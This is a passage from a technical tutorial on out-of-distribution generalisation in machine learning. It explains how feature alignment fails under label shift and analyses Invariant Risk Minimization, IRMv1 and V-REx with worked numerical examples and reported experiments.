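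As in the cow example, the kind of shift depends on which features we use. The full inputs undergo only a covariate shift, but the relation between x₁ and the label reverses. Johansson and colleagues prove that a representation can never lower the best joint error, J, because every classifier on the features is also a classifier on the inputs, so restricting ourselves to features leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. For the same reason, the divergence, d, can't rise. During training we can observe the improvement in d but not the possible harm to J.

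Domain generalisation is partly protected from these failures because all its source domains have labels. If both of Zhao and colleagues' domains were sources, the prediction loss would include the errors in both and rule out the bad extractor. If a second labelled source covered the whole square, x₁ would predict the label there no better than chance, and the loss would reveal this. More varied sources rule out more bad features. But the same clash can still occur between the sources and the unseen domain, and no penalty on the sources can detect it.

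### The cost of label shift

If labels have different frequencies in two domains, aligned features force errors even when perfect classification is possible. Suppose 50% of the examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, and the features have the same distribution in both. Any classifier on these features then predicts "positive" for the same share of examples in each domain, and that share cannot match both 50% and 90%.

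The share of predicted positives can differ from the share of true positives only because of errors. The error rate is therefore at least |q − 0.5| in the first domain and at least |q − 0.9| in the second, and the two errors together are at least

|q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

The inequality holds because q cannot be near both 0.5 and 0.9. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first domain has q = 0.5, so it misclassifies at least 40% of examples in the second. The inequality holds regardless of the algorithm, the amount of data or the size of the network.

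Approximate alignment helps only a little. If the shares of predicted positives in the two domains can differ by up to 0.1, the errors still add up to at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The sum of the errors is at least half the squared difference between the label distance and the feature distance, as long as the label distance is larger. For 50% and 90% positives with perfect alignment, this bound is only about 0.07, much weaker than the one from the simple argument.

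An ideal feature is 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one. Even this feature has a squared MMD of about 0.13 between these two domains with the Gaussian kernel used above, so a matching method penalises it. In domain generalisation, the prediction loss on the labelled sources opposes this penalty, and the outcome depends on the weight λ.

Experiments support the theory. Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Johansson and colleagues used the handwritten digits of MNIST as the source and removed digit classes from an otherwise identical target. A model trained on the source alone should do well here, because the target contains nothing new, but the adversarial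 model did steadily worse as they removed more classes.

They then kept that model's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a model trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features still contained enough information to identify the digits. The damage probably came from moving some target digits to where the source classifier expected other digits.

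This experiment also suggests that the source and target feature distributions don't need to be equal. If the source contains all ten digits and the target only seven of them, the source already covers every digit in the target. Johansson and colleagues therefore propose to penalise only the parts of the target where source examples are scarce. Their bound replaces the divergence with a measure of this lack of coverage, but it still contains a term for information lost in the representation, which nobody can observe without target labels.

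### Matching within each class

One response to label shift is to compare positives with positives and negatives with negatives. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2019) computes the squared MMD between every pair of source domains separately for each class and averages the results. This penalty is zero for the ideal feature from the last example.

When both domains have labels, this penalty also applies to the bad extractor of Zhao and colleagues. Its features for source positives all lie above 1/2 and its features for target positives all lie below, so the two sets do not overlap. The extractor that uses 2 − x is not penalised.

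However, matching within classes doesn't keep the classes apart, and a constant feature still has a penalty of zero. Hu and colleagues therefore add terms that push the class averages away from each other and pull each example towards its own class's average.

Hu and colleagues justify the approach with an assumption about cause and effect. In many classification tasks the label causes the input, as when someone decides to write a seven and then writes it. The frequency of sevens and the way people write them can then vary independently, so it makes sense to treat the two separately. Earlier kernel methods assumed either covariate shift or fixed label frequencies. This method needs neither assumption, but it does need a transformation of the inputs whose distribution within each class is nearly the same in all the source domains and in the unseen one.

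If that condition holds exactly, a fixed classifier has the same error rate on each class in every domain, and only the class frequencies change. This guarantees that its overall error never exceeds its highest error on any one class. For example, a classifier that misclassifies 2% of positives and 10% of negatives has an overall error of 6% when half the examples are positive, 2.8% when 90% are, and never more than 10%. The guarantee is weak if the error on one class is high. In the pneumonia example, a model that always predicts "healthy" is wrong for only 0.1% of patients before the outbreak, but it misses every case of the disease.

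### Reweighting for unlabelled targets

Domain adaptation can't match feature distributions within each class directly, because the target has no labels. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reweights the source examples instead. Each class gets a weight equal to its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, positives get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negatives get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then also has 90% positives, and the method aligns the target features with those of the weighted source.

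The target frequencies are unknown, but the model's own predictions help to estimate them, as in the correction for label shift by Lipton and colleagues. Suppose the current classifier recognises 80% of the positives and 90% of the negatives in the source, and predicts "positive" for 73% of the target. Write w₁ and w₀ for the weights of positives and negatives. In the source, correctly recognised positives make up 40% of all examples, and negatives mistaken for positives make up 5%. If the classifier behaves the same way on each class in the target, then

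0.40w₁ + 0.05w₀ = 0.73.

The same reasoning for the predicted negatives gives 0.10w₁ + 0.45w₀ = 0.27. Solving the two equations gives the correct weights, w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. In practice, the method updates its estimate repeatedly during training and doesn't allow negative weights.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues made 100 adaptation tasks with different label frequencies from two sets of digit images. Their reweighted domain-adversarial network beat the ordinary one on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the advantage grew with the difference in label frequencies. In another test, they used pictures of everyday objects and kept only 30% of the source examples for half the classes. Target accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation and 51.8% with the ordinary adversarial network, so alignment barely helped. The reweighted version reached 57.6%, and a version given the true class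 frequencies reached 60.9%. These figures are each method's best accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. They therefore overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, especially the ordinary adversarial network, whose accuracy falls as training continues.

Reweighting corrects the class frequencies but doesn't ensure that each target class aligns with the same class in the source. In Zhao and colleagues' example, both domains have 50% positives, so all the weights are 1 and the bad extractor still aligns the domains perfectly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that aligning the target with the weighted source matches the distributions within each class if every class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region in both domains. That is close to assuming that the transfer has already succeeded. The method also needs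 unlabelled target data to estimate the weights, and the authors leave its extension to domain generalisation for future work.

### When the stable distribution is the wrong one

Both repairs assume that good features have a stable distribution within each class. The small example by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why this assumption matters. Y is a number in that example, so the equivalent of matching within classes is comparing a feature's distribution at each fixed value of Y.

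In that example, X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1 in both source domains, so its distribution given Y is the same in both and the penalty is zero. Given Y, X₁ has mean Y/2 and variance σ²/2, which is 5 in the first domain and 10 in the second, so its penalty is positive. Matching given the label would therefore favour the unreliable X₂ over the safe X₁. Matching the overall distributions doesn't help either, because the variance of X₁ also doubles from one domain to the other.

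Hu and colleagues' causal assumption fails here because X₁ is a cause of the label, not an effect. The best prediction of Y from X₁ still remains stable, which is the kind of invariance IRM is designed to find.

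## What does Invariant Risk Minimization ask of a representation?

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) requires a representation g on which a single classifier f is optimal in every source domain at once. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a minimisation with a condition:

min Σₑ Rᵉ(f∘g), with the minimum over f and g,

provided that, in every source domain e, no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk than f.

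Even if average performance is good, g fails the condition if training a new classifier on the same features for one domain would lower the error there. If g meets the condition, Arjovsky and colleagues call f∘g an invariant predictor. The sum of risks still matters because a useless constant feature can also meet the condition, as it can with distribution matching.

### Equal predictions instead of equal features

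We can restate the condition without mentioning classifiers. Suppose the features of an example are h and the classifier predicts c. Under squared loss, the expected loss is

E[(Y − c)² | h] = Var(Y | h) + (E[Y | h] − c)².

Only the last term depends on c, so the best prediction is the expected label, E[Y | h]. The same is true for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If a fraction q of the examples with features h are positive, the expected loss of predicting the probability c is −q log c − (1 − q) log(1 − c), which is lowest at c = q. So if f can be any function, two domains share an optimal f exactly when E[Y | h] is the same in both for every h that occurs in both.

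For labels with two values, this condition fixes the whole distribution of the label given the features. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) therefore writes the condition as independence, meaning that once we know the features, the domain provides no further information about the label. For numerical labels under squared loss, only the mean given the features has to agree across domains, and the spread around it may differ.

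Two of the earlier medical examples show how this differs from matching feature distributions. One used age to predict a disease at two hospitals, and the other used a cough to predict pneumonia before and during an outbreak.

| Feature | Patients who have it | Sick patients who have it | Disease rate among those who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 20% and 60% | 56% and 88% | 10% and 10% |
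| Cough | 10.1% and 13.5% | 80% and 80% | 0.8% and 30% |

Age satisfies IRM's condition, since the disease rate among younger patients is also the same at both hospitals. Both kinds of distribution matching penalise age. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the inputs take finitely many values and a fixed rule with label noise produces the labels, then for almost every pair of input distributions, no informative representation has matching distributions within each class. The cough does have matching distributions within each class, but it fails IRM's condition. It is still a good feature, so IRM is a poor choice when mainly the label frequencies change.

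### Only one regression stays the same

In the earlier example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The variance σ² of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other. The least-squares weights are as follows.

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs give two estimates of Y, with error variances of σ² and 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights change with σ². Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both domains, so IRM selects it.

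ERM, as we saw, gives X₂ a weight of 15/16. One might hope that a more cautious objective, which minimises the larger of the two training errors, would do better. The error of the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

The bracket is never negative, so the error at σ² = 20 is always at least as large as the error at σ² = 10. Minimising the larger error means fitting the noisier domain, which gives X₂ a weight of 0.95. Some robust methods first subtract a baseline from each error, such as the variance of Y in that domain. Here that makes the σ² = 10 error the larger one, so these methods fit that domain instead and give X₂ a weight of 0.91. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, worst-case training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors (or at least finding a stationary point of one). In this example, minimising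 any such average gives X₂ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

Distribution matching also fails here, as we saw, because the distribution of X₁ differs between the domains.

### From a condition to a penalty

IRM is hard to compute as stated, because checking the condition for a single g requires solving a separate minimisation in every domain. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists across two domains is NP-hard for linear models, so no efficient algorithm is likely to work in every case. Arjovsky and colleagues approximate IRM with an ordinary training objective, IRMv1. They derive it in four steps, starting with squared loss and a linear classifier with weights w.

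Invariant Risk Minimization replaces the optimality condition with a penalty, so the objective becomes the sum of the risks plus λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each domain.

Invariant Risk Minimization needs a measure of how far the classifier w is from the best weights for each domain. The squared distance between them is an obvious but poor choice. For example, in the representation (X₁, cX₂), c sets how strongly X₂ is present, and the classifier w = (1, 0) uses only X₁. When σ² = 10 and c is not zero, least squares gives the second feature a weight of 0.91/c, which undoes the scaling. As c approaches zero, this weight and the distance both grow without limit.

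The alternative is to measure how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution. Under these equations, the average product of the prediction error and each feature is zero. Here that average is zero for X₁ and −10c for cX₂, so the squared violation is 100c².

| c | Squared distance to the best weights | Squared violation of the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
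| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1,000,000 |

Gradient descent on the distance would increase c, making X₂ more prominent in the representation, and would miss the isolated zero at c = 0. The violation, by contrast, falls smoothly to zero as X₂ disappears from the representation.

**3. Fix the classifier.** Training could still make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the model's behaviour. If we divide all the features by 10 and multiply w by 10, every prediction stays the same but the squared violation falls by a factor of 100. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. In principle, this doesn't limit the predictions the model can make, because g can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

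**4. Reduce the classifier to one number.** They prove that, for linear models with convex losses, the fixed classifier can be the number 1, so that g outputs the prediction itself. The violation is then proportional to the derivative of the risk with respect to w, which also exists for cross-entropy and other losses. This gives

min Σₑ [ Rᵉ(g) + λ (dRᵉ(w·g)/dw at w = 1)² ], with the minimum over g.

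The multiplier w stays fixed at 1 during training. The derivative of a domain's error with respect to w shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower that error. If it would, multiplying by 1 isn't the optimal classifier for that domain.

We can check this on the ERM predictor, X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. Its derivative is +0.59 at σ² = 10 and −0.59 at σ² = 20, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and slightly too small in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, so the predictor receives a positive penalty.

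Among all predictors of the form aX₁ + bX₂, only two have a penalty of zero. Half the derivative is

σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²,

and this can be zero at two different values of σ² only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The candidates are therefore X₁ and the constant prediction 0. Their errors sum to 30 and 60 over the two domains, so the risk term favours X₁.

The example also shows two practical difficulties. First, gradient descent that starts near 0 can get stuck there, because the predictor X₁/2, halfway between the two solutions, has a penalty of 125. Second, λ has to be very large. Even at λ = 10,000, the minimum of the objective gives X₂ a weight of about 0.12, because near the solution the penalty grows only with the fourth power of that weight. Arjovsky and colleagues' short program for a version of this example weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the errors.

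To estimate the penalty from a batch of examples, the program splits the batch into random halves, computes the derivative on each half and multiplies the two results. Squaring a single noisy estimate of the derivative would overestimate the penalty on average.

A small penalty doesn't guarantee an invariant predictor, especially outside the linear case. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that has a tiny penalty but behaves like ERM on new domains. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines the gap between IRM and its softened version, IRMv1.

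### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a task they built from MNIST's handwritten digits. They controlled exactly how reliable each feature was.

1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%. From here on, the flipped labels count as correct, so a perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time.
3. Choose a colour, red or green, that agrees with the label, then switch it with a probability of 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

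Predicting from colour alone is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, more often than predicting from the digit's shape, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
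| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relies mainly on colour and does much worse than guessing on the test. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the most that colour and shape allow on average, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRMv1 comes close to the greyscale model, which gets no colour information. But IRMv1's accuracy drops by about four points from training to test, which suggests that it still uses colour to some extent.

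The result shows that the penalty can work in a neural network, but the task was easy in some respects. The digits and labels have the same frequencies in every domain, so Arjovsky and colleagues accept that matching features within each class could in principle solve it equally well. The comparison also depends on tuning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) marks results of this kind as tuned on the test set, which is impossible for a truly unseen domain.

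The timing of the penalty was one of the most sensitive settings. The same paper reports the best results from increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network learns to make a constant prediction, much like the solution at 0 in the small example. If the increase comes too late, the network has already memorised the training labels. Its errors in both domains are then close to zero, and so is the penalty, whichever features the network uses.

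There was a similar pattern in more recent experiments on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on features from DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. One task was to predict which of two professions a person had from a short biography. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of examples in one training domain and 80% in the other, and always contradicted it in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

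In another of their tests, the misleading cue was an actor's name inserted into film reviews. A moderate penalty (λ = 10) raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%. They also varied how much a cue's reliability differed between the training domains. When the reliability did not differ, IRMv1 did no better than ERM, as the theory predicts, because identical domains don't reveal which features are unstable.

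In all these tests, the experimenters reverse a cue that they had deliberately made unstable in training. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes that there was limited evidence that it was better than ERM.

### Why invariance points to causes

IRM grew out of a statistical method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that if we know all the direct causes of Y, the way Y depends on them stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. A disturbance may change the causes themselves or the effects of Y, but as long as it leaves Y's own mechanism alone, the same equation produces Y:

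Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε.

Here X_S contains the direct causes of Y, and the noise ε is independent of them and has the same distribution in every domain. This may not hold if X_S omits some of the causes or includes effects of Y.

Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the input variables. It rejects a subset if the regression weights or the errors differ significantly between domains, then returns the variables common to all the remaining subsets. If the remaining subsets are {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃}, it returns only X₁.

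If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the variables common to all passing subsets can only be true causes. The procedure may therefore miss causes, but it rarely includes a false one. With data from a single domain, it typically returns no variables, because the empty subset passes the test.

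Searching over subsets of variables doesn't suit images, however. Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Also, no single pixel causes the label "cow". IRM instead trains a representation g, which can build new features from the pixels.

IRM also relaxes the requirement on the noise. In the example above, the regression on X₁ has an error variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Given enough data, invariant causal prediction would therefore reject X₁ and every other subset, even though X₁ is the only direct cause of Y. Under squared loss, IRM requires only that the expected value of Y given the features be the same in every domain, so it accepts X₁.

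Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. An intervention is valid if it leaves the expected value of Y given its causes unchanged, keeps the noise in Y within a finite range and creates no causal loops. The result covers every domain that valid interventions can produce, but the training data contain only a few of them, and how many are enough is a separate question.

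With only a few domains, an invariant feature need not be a cause. Grunenwald and colleagues treat a film's genre as a cause of the words in its plot summary, so their classifier has to predict a cause from its effects. IRMv1 still beat ERM on this task, but they had kept the genre frequencies equal. If those frequencies change, the words can fail IRM's condition in the same way as the cough.

### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

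V-REx, a variant proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replaces IRM's condition with a simpler one. It penalises the variance of the training risks:

min Σₑ Rᵉ(h) + β Var(R¹, …, Rᴹ), with the minimum over models h.

In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, and one that uses shape has 25% in both. If we use these error rates as the risks, colour has the lower sum, 0.30 against 0.50, but a variance of 0.0025, compared with zero for shape. Shape therefore has the lower V-REx objective when β exceeds 80. In the experiment, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, close to IRMv1's 66.9%.

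IRM and V-REx differ when the distribution of inputs changes between domains but P(Y|X) does not. The unprocessed input then already satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM adds nothing to ERM. V-REx can still help by making a model with limited capacity devote more of it to the domain where it does badly. V-REx outperformed IRMv1 on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits, classes or shades also varied between the training domains, but it was not easy to tune. At strong imbalances, only 2% to 24% of its random settings beat chance, compared with none of 340 for IRMv1.

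Equal errors are misleading when some domains are noisier than others. In the example of X₁ and X₂, the error of aX₁ + bX₂ is the same at both values of σ² only if the bracket in the error formula is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. Requiring strictly equal risks therefore selects X₂, the unreliable effect, with an error of 1 in each domain. The safe predictor X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalises that difference even though no predictor based on X₁ alone can remove it. If σ² stays fixed and the noise in X₂ varies instead, equal errors require b = 0, and V-REx selects X₁.

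## When does Invariant Risk Minimization find the invariant predictor?

In the example with X₁ and X₂, two source domains were enough to leave X₁ as the only useful invariant predictor. With more features, IRM can fail because some combination of unreliable features may happen to behave the same way in every source domain but differently in a new one. The number of domains needed to rule this out depends on the data and on whether we solve IRM itself or IRMv1, the penalised objective that replaces it in practice.

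### The guarantee for linear data

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression. The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the stable features Z₁. Other features, Z₂, may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way, and this dependence can vary across domains. The algorithm receives only X, a vector of d numbers that mixes Z₁ and Z₂ linearly, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from X.

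The representation is a matrix Φ of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and discards d − r. According to the theorem, if a single classifier on Φ is optimal in every source domain and those domains lie in "linear general position", then the resulting predictor is invariant in every possible domain.

The proof shows what general position means. Let x be the difference between the weights of the learned predictor and those of the correct one, γ·Z₁. For each domain e, take the average product of the prediction error and each input:

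qₑ = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε].

If the classifier is optimal in domain e, this average is zero for every combination of inputs that Φ keeps. All the vectors qₑ therefore lie in the discarded space, which has d − r dimensions. If x were not zero, general position would require these vectors to span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible. So x is zero, and the learned predictor is the correct one.

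Two random halves of one dataset never satisfy the requirement, since they give the same vector apart from sampling noise. Domains that do differ satisfy it in all but exceptional cases once there are more than

d − r + d/r

of them. The term d/r is there because the requirement must hold for every x at once. The vector x has d free coordinates, and each domain beyond the first d − r imposes r conditions on them. With 100 inputs, the formula gives 199 domains at rank 1, 100 at rank 10 and 52 at rank 50. A representation that keeps more therefore needs fewer domains, but, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* points out, the theorem doesn't connect this rank to the solution that the IRM objective selects.

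Arjovsky and colleagues call their count of required domains pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs, half of them stable, the formula gives 12 domains at rank 10. They used three, and IRMv1 still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. They could not prove a comparable theorem for non-linear representations.

### More domains than environmental features

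*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* finds an exact threshold for a model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every domain. The d_e environmental features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² change between domains. The algorithm receives a function of all the features, from which they can in principle be recovered, and has unlimited data from each source domain.

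Suppose the function is linear. With more than d_e source domains, any linear predictor that meets IRM's condition ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases and constant predictions. With d_e or fewer domains and linearly independent means, some predictor that uses environmental features also meets the condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

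For example, suppose there is one invariant feature with mean y and two environmental features, all with variance 1. The environmental means are (2y, y) in the first source domain and (y, 2y) in the second. The sum of the two environmental features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both domains, so the same classifier on it is optimal in both. The invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy. Adding the sum raises this to 99%, so IRM includes the sum. If both environmental means change sign in a new domain, accuracy falls to 7%.

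A third source domain with means (2y, 2y) rules out the sum, whose mean there is 4y. No other combination of the two features has the same mean in all three domains, so IRM has to use the invariant feature. In general, a bad solution has d_e + 1 unknowns, which are the d_e weights and the one mean that the weighted sum must have in every domain. Each domain adds one equation, and with d_e + 1 equations the only solution is normally zero.

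This threshold is hard to meet with photographs. PACS has three source domains, but backgrounds, lighting and cameras probably vary in far more than three ways.

Matching feature distributions can need far fewer domains. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) extend the model by also giving the environmental features a different, partly random covariance matrix in each domain. They prove that ERM and IRM can still fail with d_e domains or fewer, whereas their algorithm succeeds with a number that grows only with log d_e. In each round, the algorithm takes a new group of domains and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances within each class match across the group. If each round removed half of the remaining environmental dimensions, removing 1,000 dimensions would take about ten rounds.

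The gain depends on the invariant features having a stable distribution within each class, which X₁ did not have.

### Distant test data in the non-linear case

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that when the observed input is a non-linear function of the features, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training but behave like ERM elsewhere.

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around each class mean of every source domain, large enough to contain nearly all the data.
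2. Inside the balls, let the representation keep only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, let it keep everything, and let the classifier use the weights that ERM would choose.

In high dimensions, Gaussian data lie at almost the same distance from their mean. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, that distance is about 32, and fewer than one example in 30 trillion is further away than 39. The predictor therefore agrees with the invariant one on almost all the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. But if a new domain's means are far enough from all the source means, almost all its data fall outside the balls, where the predictor matches ERM's. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about 97.5% of the new domain's examples.

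The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. A network would have to switch rules just where its training data end, and it isn't obvious why gradient descent would produce that switch. But nothing in the objective discourages it, because the penalty depends only on the training data.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that this construction relies on domains that barely overlap. It also proves that, under other assumptions, for almost any two source domains, every predictor that full IRM accepts is invariant in the whole family. These assumptions are that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that their probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the domains. (The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere.)

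This is consistent with the Gaussian example. A representation can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways, and a typical pair of domains rules out every bad grouping. But two continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and for any two domains some bad combination fits both. Analyticity also matters, because if the probabilities are merely continuous, a relation can stay fixed throughout the source domains and change just beyond them.

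### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Even with enough domains, IRMv1 can select a predictor that full IRM would exclude. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, represents the digit's shape and differs from Y with probability 0.1 in every domain. The second bit, X₂, represents the digit's colour and differs from Y with probability 0.2 in one source domain, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain. The loss is half the squared error.

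The table compares ERM, full IRM and IRM's linear form, which requires the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero in every source domain. IRMv1 approaches the linear form as λ grows. Every prediction changes sign when both bits do.

| Method | Prediction at X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Prediction at X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Source losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
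| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The published test loss for ERM seems slightly too low, since the predictions in the table give 0.30, but the methods rank the same either way. The linear form depends on colour even more than ERM does.

To see where its solution comes from, write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let b be the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in the first source domain and 0.5 in the second. The derivative is

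(w₁² + w₂² − 0.8w₁) + b·w₂(1.6w₁ − 1).

The derivative can be zero at two values of b only if both of its parts are zero. This happens either when w₂ = 0, which gives the full IRM solution or the constant 0, or when w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ is 0.33 or −0.33. The solution with w₂ = 0.33 has the lowest training loss, so the linear form selects it. More source domains of this kind don't help, because these weights make the derivative zero at every b. The linear form still selects the same solution as long as colour's error rate stays below 0.28 in all the source domains.

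Full IRM rejects this predictor because it checks each predicted value separately. Where the prediction is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first source domain and 0.50 in the second, so the best classifier on this feature differs between the domains. The derivative tests only the overall scale of the predictions. Predictions of 0.29 are too small and predictions of 0.96 are slightly too large, and their effects on the derivative cancel.

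The damage in this example is limited to the predictions' confidence, because ERM and both forms of IRM give predictions with the same sign as X₁ and so classify 90% of the test examples correctly. The extra solutions disappear when shape's error rate is between about 15% and 85%. The rate was 25% in the original Colored MNIST, so this flaw could not appear in the task on which IRMv1 first succeeded. When the experimenters trained networks on coloured digits with the new error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. For each method, the network with the best training objective did about as badly as always predicting 0.

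When there are several invariant predictors, full IRM can select one that performs poorly in an unseen domain. Suppose two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, the average label given either one is 0.3 times its value, and no invariant predictor can use both. If the second feature is rarely 0 in the source domains, the predictor that uses it has the lower training loss, so IRM selects it. In an unseen domain, the second feature may almost always be 0, which makes the predictor nearly useless even though it is invariant.

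### Noise in finite samples

The discussion so far has used exact probabilities. Every relation estimated from a finite sample is slightly wrong, so a condition that requires exact equality may have no useful solution.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* illustrates this with three source domains in which shape has an error rate of 0.25 and colour has error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both forms of IRM find the invariant predictor. But changing each rate by at most 0.005, to imitate sampling noise, makes the linear form return the constant 0. IRMv1 tolerates the noise at small λ but switches abruptly to 0 as λ rises.

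This makes λ hard to set. The regression example needed a very large λ to remove the unreliable feature, but here a λ that is too large also removes the reliable one. Increasing λ at a suitable rate as the amount of data grows may solve the problem in theory, but the right rate is unknown.

### When the invariant features determine the label

IRM can also fail when the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features "fully informative" in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that most datasets with human labels have this property, since people label a photo of a cow by looking at the cow, not the background.

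Suppose an animal's shape s is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while the background b, also 0 or 1, equals s in 80% of the pictures in one domain and 90% in another. The rule "predict 1 if s + 0.5b > 0.75" makes no mistakes in either domain, so no classifier can improve on it and it meets IRM's condition. It would still do so if we added more domains in which b is 0 or 1. But if b measures greenness, a landscape twice as green as any in training has b = 2, and the rule then predicts 1 even when s = 0.

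Colored MNIST avoided this problem because some of its labels were flipped, so colour carried information about the label that shape did not. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM did no better than ERM on a variant where shape was fully informative about the label.

Their fix adds the information bottleneck. Among representations that predict well, this principle favours the one with the least information about the input, measured by entropy. When b agrees with s 90% of the time, the pair (s, b) has an entropy of 1.47 bits and s alone has 1 bit. Since s is enough for perfect prediction, the bottleneck discards b.

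Used alone, the bottleneck can favour spurious features over invariant ones. If the label depends on two invariant bits plus noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better, the spurious bit is both simpler and more accurate. Ahuja and colleagues therefore keep IRM's condition and choose the predictor with the lowest entropy among the invariant predictors with a low enough error. In practice, they add the variance of the predictions to the IRMv1 objective as a substitute for entropy.

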